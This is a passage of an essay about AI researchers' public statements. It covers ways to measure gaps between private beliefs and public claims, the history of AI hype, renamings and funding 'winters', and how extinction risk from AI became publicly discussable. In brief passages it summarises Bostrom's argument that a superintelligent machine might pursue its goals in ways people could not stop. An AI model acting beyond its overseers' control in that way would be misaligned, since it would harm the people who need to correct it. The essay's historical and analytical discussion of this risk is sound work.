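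Grace and Yudkowsky also draw different practical lessons. Yudkowsky wants people to act on the warning signs they can already see. Grace wants people to correct their own opinions for social pressure and make it easier for others to speak, for example by letting people discuss concerns in pairs before speaking to a large group. She also suggests that institutions write cautious policies well in advance, because a person drafting a rule for a distant emergency does not look frightened.

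### What researchers would have to measure

To show that these mechanisms affect what AI researchers say, someone would first have to compare the same researchers' private beliefs and public statements. The questions would have to match, because a researcher who says "decades" in an interview and "15 years" in an anonymous survey may be using two definitions of AGI. A gap between the average survey answer and the average newspaper quotation is weaker evidence, since the two may come from different people.

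The next quantity to measure is what researchers think the norm is. A survey can collect each researcher's own estimate and her guess at the median colleague's. There is pluralistic ignorance only if those guesses are systematically wrong. Researchers who know what their colleagues think and still keep quiet may be falsifying their preferences, but that is not pluralistic ignorance.

An experiment could estimate λ, the weight on respectability, by randomly varying which audience researchers are told will see their answers. In the worked example, the researcher who believes 50% reports 25.5% to the sceptical audience and 50% to the alarmed one. Her answer moves by 24.5 points when the norm moves by 49. This ratio, one half, equals λ/(1 + λ), so λ is 1. If real answers barely changed between audiences, honest disagreement would be a better explanation than any of these mechanisms.

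Herding is harder to detect because researchers can also have good reasons to adopt their colleagues' views. An experimenter could show researchers other people's forecasts and then ask for both an anonymous and a signed answer. Learning from the forecasts should change both answers equally, while concern for reputation should mainly change the signed one.

Testing Morris's theory requires evidence about how listeners judge advisers. Its most distinctive prediction is that a warning can lower the speaker's standing even after it has come true. An experimenter could give funders or journalists invented records of past advisers, some who had correctly warned and others who had correctly reassured, and ask whom they would consult again. If they trusted both groups equally, an honest adviser would have much less reason to withhold a warning.

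Researchers' promises can be checked against the documents a single project leaves behind, such as its grant application, internal estimates and later reports. An internal estimate well below the published target would be evidence of inflation. If the gap between the two started small and widened as the commitments grew, that would support van Lente's account in particular.

None of this would reveal the views of people who never speak in public. To learn those, someone would have to survey a random sample of the whole field confidentially, get most of the sample to respond, and compare the beliefs of those who give interviews with the beliefs of those who don't.

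## Promises, disappointments and changes of name from the 1950s to the 2000s

Nobody confidentially surveyed AI researchers in the 1950s, so historians can't directly compare what early researchers privately believed with what they said in public. But grant proposals, press reports, memoirs and interviews often show who made a claim, who the audience was and what the speaker stood to gain. This evidence supports only part of the usual story, in which AI researchers promised too much, lost their funding in two winters and learned to be careful.

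### The choice of a name

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on intelligent machines. His co-applicants were Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), they conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought ten carefully chosen men could make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one of several problems, such as language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves.

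McCarthy later explained the name in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). He and Shannon had been editing a book of papers on related subjects, and Shannon, who didn't want to seem arrogant, ruled out any title that suggested machine intelligence, so the book was called *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and for the summer project he decided to "nail the flag to the mast". In a book review quoted in *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024), he added that he had also wanted to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, which he thought misguided. The name was therefore boundary-work in Gieryn's sense as well as an advertisement.

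The foundation gave $7,500, half of what they had asked for. According to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*, the official who heard the first pitch had been unsure there would be money for such a visionary project. Most participants came for short periods, and by McCarthy's account they did no real joint work and wrote no report. The project was still a good way to gain standing. When McCarthy and Minsky asked for an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958, they met enthusiasm instead of a blank stare, which McCarthy credits partly to the name "artificial intelligence".

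McCarthy adds that the organisations that resisted the name longest contributed little to the subject. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon are an exception. They called their work "complex information processing" for years, yet by McCarthy's account they were among the few people at Dartmouth with results from a working program. The bold name was also a disadvantage in some places. IBM turned against AI in 1959, and McCarthy thinks Rochester's career there probably suffered because of his enthusiasm for it.

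### Simon and Newell's forecasts

Newell and Simon were modest about the name but not about their predictions. In a talk to operations researchers, published in 1958, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music of real aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. Their audience advised businesses and the armed forces on decisions, so it included likely users and sponsors of such machines.

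Simon made an even bolder prediction in 1960. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes him in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) as saying that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". He predicted that more of the working population would then be "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant) and fewer would be scientists and executives.

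No computer became chess champion or produced an important theorem within the ten years. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997. Psychologists did begin writing theories as programs, though most theories never took that form. A few famous failures don't show how often the field's forecasts were wrong, because people tend to remember the embarrassing ones. Haigh points out that forecasters in the same era were also too optimistic about computer graphics and databases, but that engineers in those areas eventually surpassed the predictions.

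Simon had reasons to impress sponsors. He and Newell had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up to support the US Air Force, and RAND gave them a computer and a programmer. But he probably believed what he said, even though it went beyond the evidence. In January 1956 he told a class that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas, and the students were in no position to fund him. He also attached dates to his forecasts, which someone who doubted them would have had reason to avoid.

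### The perceptron and its critics

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. The machine would learn to classify images by adjusting the strength of connections between simple artificial neurons. Nobody had built one yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on an IBM computer, which correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

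Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved and explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* how little the demonstration proved. The perceptron grouped images by how much they overlapped on its artificial retina, so it could not have told squares from triangles of similar size if Rosenblatt had scattered both shapes on both sides of the field.

Marshall Yovits, who oversaw the Navy's funding of the project, told Olazaran that the Navy and Rosenblatt's laboratory had both welcomed the publicity, since a government body needs public support. Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he was partly to blame for the coverage. He had told reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and in 1959 he wrote that his machine was the first "capable of having original ideas".

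He could be much more careful with specialists. His main book, published in 1962, lists fifteen unsolved problems, including the lack of an efficient way to train networks with several layers. He described the difficulty of separating a figure from its background as one of the "most baffling impediments" to further progress. This is fairly good evidence for the mixed hypothesis, in which researchers inflate claims for some audiences and not for others. The remark about original ideas is an exception, because it appeared in a technical paper.

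Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, became his chief opponent. He favoured symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. In 1969 he and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not perform certain tasks. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research and said that neural networks were using up money and effort. Minsky described the attempt to kill the perceptron, or at least establish its limits, as a kind of social service to the AI community. The critics were thus competing with Rosenblatt for funds and had an interest in the outcome, just as he had an interest in publicity.

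Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct but did not cover networks with several layers, about which they offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement". Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored. Most of the field nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Olazaran later argued that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an established field with its own funding and authority, and that the official history of the dispute helped to legitimise that field.

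His theory makes it hard for him to say how much the technical problems mattered, because he holds that one side's technical superiority results from how a controversy ends and so cannot explain the ending. Yet he reports that two other leading neural-network groups had abandoned the approach before 1969, partly because they couldn't train networks with several layers. Rosenblatt also lost funding because of the Mansfield Amendment, which required the Pentagon to support only research with direct military relevance. The book completed a decline that had begun years earlier.

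After researchers exaggerated the perceptron's abilities in 1958, many of them dismissed neural networks for most of two decades, much longer than the publicity had lasted. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh reports that a leading AI textbook of 1983 dismissed neural networks in two sentences. Three years later, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. Neural networks now underlie most systems that people call AI.

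Another press story from the period shows how hard it is to know what researchers believed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. Charles Rosen, whose robot the article described, told Olazaran that the article contained a lot of rubbish but was good in some ways, because "we got a lot of notoriety from it". People still attribute the forecast to Minsky, although it is uncertain whether he made it or believed it.

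### Outside critics and the field's replies

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for RAND. He compared AI researchers' forecasts with their results and concluded that, like alchemists, they had mistaken some early successes for the start of steady progress. He argued that human thought depends on abilities that programs lacked, such as background awareness, tolerance of ambiguity and a sense of what is essential in a situation. The title was boundary-work too, since it placed the field among the pseudosciences. Dreyfus had a stake in the dispute, because AI researchers were claiming to solve problems that philosophers regarded as theirs.

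Papert answered Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could do a job because Dreyfus couldn't imagine how one would, and he made the essay long to prove that such errors were not occasional. He also mentioned having heard that refuting "defamatory charges" against Simon was pointless, since other people really had made false claims about AI's achievements. Whoever told him this apparently accepted part of Dreyfus's complaint.

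The reaction to Dreyfus was also personal. He had written that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program, so researchers at MIT were delighted when their own program beat Dreyfus in 1967. Dreyfus, who taught at MIT, later said that his colleagues in AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum disagreed with Dreyfus's position but made a point of eating with him openly because he disapproved of how the others behaved. Any junior researchers at MIT who had doubts about AI could see that they might be shunned for voicing them.

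In the 1970s AI researchers turned from general methods of reasoning to representing knowledge. Haigh attributes this shift partly to criticism from Dreyfus and Weizenbaum.

The applied mathematician James Lighthill had more power over the field than Dreyfus, because he was advising a funder. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned him to review AI, and he reported in 1973. According to Haigh, the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's leading AI centre. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain. He opposed the ambitious work, much of it on robots, that was meant to join them in a general science of machine intelligence. He speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children.

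The council published several replies along with the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended the work in the middle as basic research. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh argued that AI was valuable mainly for what it could reveal about the human mind. He called such research "cognitive science", a name still in use. Michie defended his programme. McCarthy understood AI as the study of problem-solving in its own right, whether by people or machines, and objected in a separate review that Lighthill had left no place for it.

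All these men had something to protect, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong. Haigh draws on the historian Jon Agar to explain why the attack was effective. AI researchers had blurred the categories that Lighthill separated, which let them present narrow achievements as steps towards general intelligence but also left them exposed to anyone who asked what a particular program had to do with it.

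### Warnings from inside the field

Drew McDermott, then a young AI researcher, wrote in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that AI had always been "on the border of respectability". The paper appeared in the bulletin of AI's professional interest group. He said that his colleagues became defensive and wrapped themselves in "the cloak of Science" when critics called them crackpots, but that in private they were proud of exploring weird ideas. This is rare testimony about a difference between researchers' public and private behaviour, but it concerns how scientific they tried to appear, not whether they secretly expected more or less of their machines.

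McDermott's best-known complaint was about names inside programs. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND can easily believe that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. He thought the name of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver had caused needless excitement, and that "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better. He also mocked papers that described a grand program and then admitted that only a preliminary version existed. He ended by saying he had faith that other fields had equally bad faults.

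Nobody seems to have shunned him for this. He became a professor at Yale, and in 1984 he chaired a panel at the conference of the main American AI association. His complaints about inflated language overlapped with Dreyfus's, but he was addressing colleagues and wanted AI to succeed. The comparison suggests that AI researchers tolerated criticism of their claims better than criticism of their goal, though it rests on only two people.

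*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion held during a boom, when companies and governments were investing heavily in AI. McDermott described "deep unease" among experienced researchers and imagined the worst case, in which the big government projects and every start-up would fail within five years and researchers would hurriedly rename their work. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought it unlikely but wanted his colleagues to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

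Roger Schank, another Yale professor, said a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had answered that he could do all the things he promised within ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He now worried about large companies whose AI groups had little training. He expected the companies' presidents to complain to the Pentagon's leaders when these groups disappointed their employers.

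Others did not think disappointment would bring disaster. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed one of the most successful commercial AI systems, said his clients usually expected less of a proposed system than he did. He thought people with false expectations would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA expected some failures but predicted continued government support. An audience member asked about the agency's speech-recognition programme, which had lost its funding in the 1970s after people judged it a failure. Ohlander, who was not at DARPA then, blamed politics and a wish to fund new things, and said the chance of this happening again was "nil".

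The journalist Mitchell Waldrop said the public's fears about computers were as exaggerated as its hopes but had some basis. He urged researchers to take a position on unemployment, surveillance and the loss of human control over daily life, as physicists did on arms control. The rest of the discussion was mostly about funding, training and the press. The researchers were trying to lower other people's expectations of what AI could do, and they said they were doing so to protect research funding.

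### The collapse of expert systems and the new names

Much of the money for AI in the 1980s went to expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. John McDermott's program XCON worked out how to configure computers that customers had ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

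Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known promoter of expert systems, made bigger claims to a wider audience. Haigh describes Feigenbaum's successful campaign to persuade Americans that Japan's Fifth Generation computer project threatened their country's lead and that only massive public investment could save it. Feigenbaum also co-founded three companies in the field. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which it promoted to Congress by promising military uses such as self-driving vehicles. Galanos, in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, describes it as a ten-year, $1 billion programme.

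DARPA abandoned its flagship vehicle project at the end of 1987. Companies found that systems meant to replace experts needed specialist staff to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems, and few other companies could afford that many. Sales fell and investors stopped backing start-ups. The outcome was broadly similar to Drew McDermott's worst case, though some companies and government projects survived.

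Researchers and companies also renamed their work. In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh writes that AI no longer brought corporate groups resources and respect, and that some of these groups continued under other names. In the 1990s, companies sold rule-based software as "business logic". Galanos reports that a 1989 plan to extend the DARPA programme replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" in its goals.

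Other cases look like avoidance but have more than one explanation. Neural-network researchers often described their work as machine learning or pattern recognition. Galanos traces this to the perceptron controversy, after which they avoided the AI label. But researchers in symbolic AI had also defined the field to exclude them, and Haigh cites evidence that pattern recognition had been a largely separate community since the 1950s, often based in engineering schools. IBM's speech-recognition group, whose statistical methods later transformed language processing, did not regard its work as AI. The name "informatics" is similarly ambiguous, since Edinburgh's AI department became part of a School of Informatics in 1998, but so did its computer science department.

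Researchers and promoters could also make very ambitious claims under a modest name. In the 1980s promoters often used "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence", and Feigenbaum insisted that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. Someone who counted only how often researchers used the term AI would have mistaken the change of name for caution.

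John Markoff of the *New York Times* gave the most direct report of embarrassment in October 2005, when he wrote that at the field's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term artificial intelligence "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". Markoff had covered the computer industry for decades, so his account deserves some weight, but he did not estimate how many people avoided the term. Others kept the name, including Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* became the standard undergraduate text around the world.

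### Did overpromising cause the winters?

The first AI winter is usually dated from 1974 to 1980 and blamed on Lighthill's report, with a second beginning in the late 1980s. Haigh accepts the second but denies that the first happened. He notes that SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American association for computing, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew by about 23% a year over those last five years, compared with about 19% a year in the four years before Lighthill reported. The whole association grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became more common in English-language books through the 1970s, and that nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

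These figures rule out a general loss of interest. They reveal less about funding, since a student whose laboratory had lost its grant could still pay a membership fee. Haigh describes the sources and conditions of funding but gives no total for the decade. In the 1960s ARPA, as DARPA was then called, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or specific deliverables. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research not directly related to military needs. The big laboratories suffered most, and their members were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. In an interview summarised by the podcast network TWiT, Haigh called their experience a "frost".

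For the 1970s, then, overpromising was at most one cause among several. Congress was reacting to the Vietnam War and to military influence over universities, and its rules affected cautious researchers as well as boastful ones. Lighthill's report did damage AI in Britain, but Haigh finds it unclear whether the damage spread abroad. Machine translation better fits the usual lesson that overpromising leads to lost funding. American sponsors funded it generously until 1966, when a scientific panel published a damning report on its progress, after which the money dried up.

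The lesson also holds up better for the 1980s, when promoters promised products and customers could see that many were not worth the cost. But Haigh's comparison with relational databases counts against a simple version of the lesson. Relational databases also began with bold and disputed ideas, and start-ups close to universities sold them to businesses. They worked well enough for ordinary companies to use, and the industry thrived. The promises about expert systems did harm because the products fell short of them. Reagan-era budget cuts also contributed to DARPA's retreat. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so technical failure did not lead to a winter everywhere.

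None of these comparisons shows what would have happened if researchers had promised less. Expert systems might have grown slowly and avoided a crash, or Congress might have funded something else and the field might have stayed small. Newell and Simon prospered without the name "artificial intelligence", but they made some of the boldest forecasts, so their success doesn't show what modesty would have achieved.

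The evidence that failure taught the field caution is weaker. The critics of the 1960s and 1970s did not prevent the boom of the 1980s, and neither did McDermott's article. Schank publicly regretted his old promises and mentioned his new company in the same talk. After the crash many researchers did narrow their aims. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that nobody talked about replicating the full range of human intelligence any longer and described "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Researchers may have learned to promise less, but they may equally have sincerely lost confidence or adapted to what funders would now support.

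### Fear of a winter

People can react to an AI winter that they expect or have only read about. In the clearest example, an audience member at the 1984 panel, who worked for one of the 50 largest American companies, said that his four-person group was already replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI". He called this "expectation management". Money for AI was still growing, the crash was several years away, and the old name could still have helped his group.

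The panellists who used the phrase "AI Winter" that day meant a possible future event. As precedents, they and the audience mentioned specific disappointments in machine translation and speech recognition. The account of two past winters became common later. Haigh thinks online summaries, including Wikipedia's, did more than scholarly work to spread the story of the first winter. A researcher who learned the history from those summaries would believe that the whole field had collapsed twice after overpromising, and would see more reason to discourage a colleague's bold claim than the record supports.

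We don't know how often this happened. Markoff's computer scientists had lived through a real slump, which could have made them careful even without a mistaken history. To separate the effect of the story from that of the slump, a historian would need cases like that of the man in the audience, in which people with secure funding changed what they said and gave fear of a winter as their reason.

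## How extinction risk became something AI researchers could discuss in public, 2008 to 2026

In 2008 few AI researchers spoke publicly about machines escaping human control. The people who discussed the subject were mostly science-fiction writers and futurists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 2023, two of the three scientists who had shared a Turing Award for deep learning signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AI systems had become far more capable by then, but the subject had also become less embarrassing as eminent people took it up. A researcher who spoke out after both changes may have learned something new or felt safer saying what she already thought.

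### A panel that reassured the public

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's most prominent professional body, elected the Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz president in 2007. Until then it had paid almost no attention to the social effects of AI, according to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a magazine profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Horvitz had known I. J. Good, the statistician who suggested in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Horvitz thought researchers should find out whether they could prepare for a bad outcome, even one they considered crazy or improbable.

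In 2008 Eric Horvitz set up a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI asked it to address the "myths and potential realities of anxieties" about it. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich, who all took part in later disputes.

The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where molecular biologists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One group of panellists suggested telling outsiders about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs said the biologists had faced urgent developments, whereas AI researchers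 openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. Some panellists attributed the sense of urgency about AI to non-experts.

Separating calm experts from excitable futurists was boundary-work, but the slow progress was also real evidence. The chairs' confidence is harder to defend, because they gave no probability and no argument that the likelihood was low. Some panellists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion, and the chairs expected this work to clarify how likely one was. The group was therefore proposing to announce that the likelihood was low before anyone had done the research.

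David McAllester, who led the group on long-term outcomes, was less certain than the summary suggests. He told Khatchadourian that claiming to be 99% certain of safety for fifty years "feels like hubris to me". Bart Selman, the other chair, remembered the general attitude as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". McAllester also wrote about the subject on his blog, so he wasn't hiding his opinion. But outsiders couldn't tell from a joint summary of what the panel thought "overall" that the leader of the relevant group disagreed with its tone.

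### Better systems and a mild letter

Bostrom, who worked at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that if a machine were much more intelligent than people, it might pursue even a harmless-sounding goal in ways they could not stop, and that learning to control such a machine might take longer than learning to build one. The argument didn't depend on any recent result in AI. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the subject had traditionally belonged to cranks, and that academics avoided it for fear of being confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things".

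The technical evidence was changing too. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, had begun to beat older methods at recognising speech and images. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least 20 years of basic research before a machine could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, said that nearly all the colleagues he talked to had seen progress they hadn't expected.

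In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI at a closed meeting in Puerto Rico. Someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fist fights. The meeting led to an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found. On 11 January the Cambridge centre CSER reported over 70 signatories in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). By the time AAAI reprinted the institute's letter in its magazine, nearly 7,000 people had signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in deep learning, and at least eight of the 25 members of Horvitz's panel.

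Researchers did not have to change their views much to sign the letter, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls" and did not mention extinction or superintelligence. The 2009 panel had already recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. It was new, though, for the signatories to put their names beside those of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Elon Musk also pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and Khatchadourian reports that academics applied for it instead of mocking him.

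### Overpopulation on Mars

A month after the letter, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively. He worried more about machines taking people's jobs.

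The comparison is persuasive only if the danger is extremely distant and early preparation is useless. Two advocates of safety research had already disputed the second point in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014). They expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but thought making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, so a danger 50 years away could be a reason to start now.

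Ng, who had been on a committee studying the problem in 2009, repeated the line in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), he added that he didn't object to such committees, "but I don't want to be on it".

Journalists often presented Ng and LeCun as speaking for the whole field. One magazine article contrasted Bill Gates's fears with the views of "genuine A.I. researchers". The blogger Scott Alexander objected in a May 2015 Slate Star Codex post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He recalled that people had first told him only internet crackpots believed in the risk. After Gates, Musk and Stephen Hawking expressed concern, people said instead that no real experts shared it. So he listed ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and Good, who expected a near-term leap in machine intelligence, saw extreme risk in it, or at least thought the subject important.

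Some of them showed signs of social pressure. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, had written that he was "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles" by taking the idea of superhuman AI seriously. Russell reported that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were telling him privately that the field must take the issue very seriously. His report is among the most direct evidence of net deflation from the period, but he named nobody, and people who shared his worries may have been especially likely to confide in him.

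Alexander's list disproved the claim that no serious researcher was concerned. But he had chosen people for their opinions, so the list couldn't show how common those opinions were. The people he listed also held different beliefs. Hans Moravec, for example, expected robots to replace humanity and welcomed the prospect.

Alexander thought the two camps were closer than the headlines implied. Both wanted a few capable people to start work on the problem, and neither wanted to ban AI research. LeCun, a leading researcher, called the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it", but he also said that people should think about an AI uprising, even if it was unlikely, and design precautions. Two years earlier he had warned that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". He was linking public exaggeration to the field's past slumps, though he may also have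 sincerely thought the claims were wrong.

### Bostrom's talk to the profession

The open letter did not make Bostrom himself respectable. In February 2016 he spoke at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix. *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) reports that Conitzer, who attended, saw a number of people complain on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others called for open-mindedness but stopped short of endorsing his ideas. In a panel after the talk, Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk had contained no data, though he quickly acknowledged that the problem itself made data hard to find.

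Conitzer, a computer scientist, attributed the hostility to the field's history. AI researchers had struggled to win scientific respect after AI winters and "careless early claims", so they avoided anything that looked like hype or fell outside science. His account is insider testimony that memories of past failure made a subject harder to discuss, though it rests on his interpretation of his colleagues' behaviour. He also gave a technical reason for their doubts. Researchers had repeatedly seen programs master a famous task, such as chess, with methods that were little use elsewhere, so they thought AI still lacked several necessary components.

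Deep learning was starting to weaken that argument, because similar techniques worked for images, speech, Atari games and Go. Conitzer noted that most researchers had dismissed deep learning before it succeeded, and he took this as a reason to distrust predictions in either direction. The complaints about Bostrom came several years into the deep-learning boom, so better systems alone had not made his subject acceptable.

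Edward Feigenbaum, who had energetically promoted expert systems in the 1980s, told Khatchadourian that discussing such things was "ridiculous" because AI was "eons away". Etzioni said that "nobody responsible" would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. Shane Legg, who co-founded the Google laboratory DeepMind and was among the people best placed to judge, had publicly predicted human-level AI by the mid-2020s, so Etzioni's standard made him irresponsible for giving his honest forecast.

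### A report about 2030

Horvitz's panel also had a more lasting successor, AI100, which Stanford University hosts. In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz traces the project to the 2008–09 study. Stone, Brooks and colleagues published AI100's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030*, in September 2016. The 17 authors, five of whom had been on Horvitz's panel, considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030 and found no cause for concern that it was an imminent threat to humankind.

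That conclusion was compatible with much of what researchers worried about AI were saying, since Bostrom had not claimed that superintelligence was imminent. The press generalized it. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* told readers that they could all take a breath, though its writer added "at least anytime soon".

In another passage, Stone and colleagues went further and dismissed the "race of superhuman robots" familiar from films. Russell criticised this in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, published in IEEE Spectrum. He found it surprising that AI researchers, who had long promised human-level machines, were now responding to fears about them by claiming that superintelligent AI was impossible.

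### How "more than 25 years" became "no threat"

Etzioni published a poll in *MIT Technology Review* later that month, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI had sent an anonymous questionnaire on his behalf in March to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long records of achievement. It contained Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41%) answered.

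| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two groups, described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and inferred that few experts saw a threat, but he had not asked about threats. Someone who expected superintelligence in 30 years and thought it would probably kill everyone would have given the same answer as someone who expected harmless superintelligence in 500 years. BioEdge then reported that 92% of the researchers thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, although the phrase was Etzioni's and no Fellow had chosen it.

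Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted a leading advocate of concern as evidence against it. Bostrom also thought that experts gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, and that he could as easily have reported in his headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

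They were right about the inference, but their own evidence also needs careful reading. In a survey Bostrom had used, more than half of the highly cited AI researchers who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity. The 15% combines "on balance bad" with "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", so it does not show that most of them saw a substantial risk of extinction.

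In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should use data to assess statements about AI risk, and that his poll supplied some. The poll did show when Fellows expected superintelligence, though 113 of those asked had not replied. Data about the danger itself were harder to get because nobody had built a superintelligent machine, and the demand for data should have counted against confident reassurance as much as against alarm.

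Etzioni's position was milder than his article. He had signed the 2015 letter, and he told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to consider on a timescale of 50 to 100 years or more. He and Russell disagreed mostly about timing and whether to prepare early. A newspaper reader could easily have concluded that Etzioni saw no danger and that Russell expected danger soon.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

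In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander called Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI "crystallized proof" that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. But none of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had yet made extinction a public cause. They were LeCun, Hinton and Bengio.

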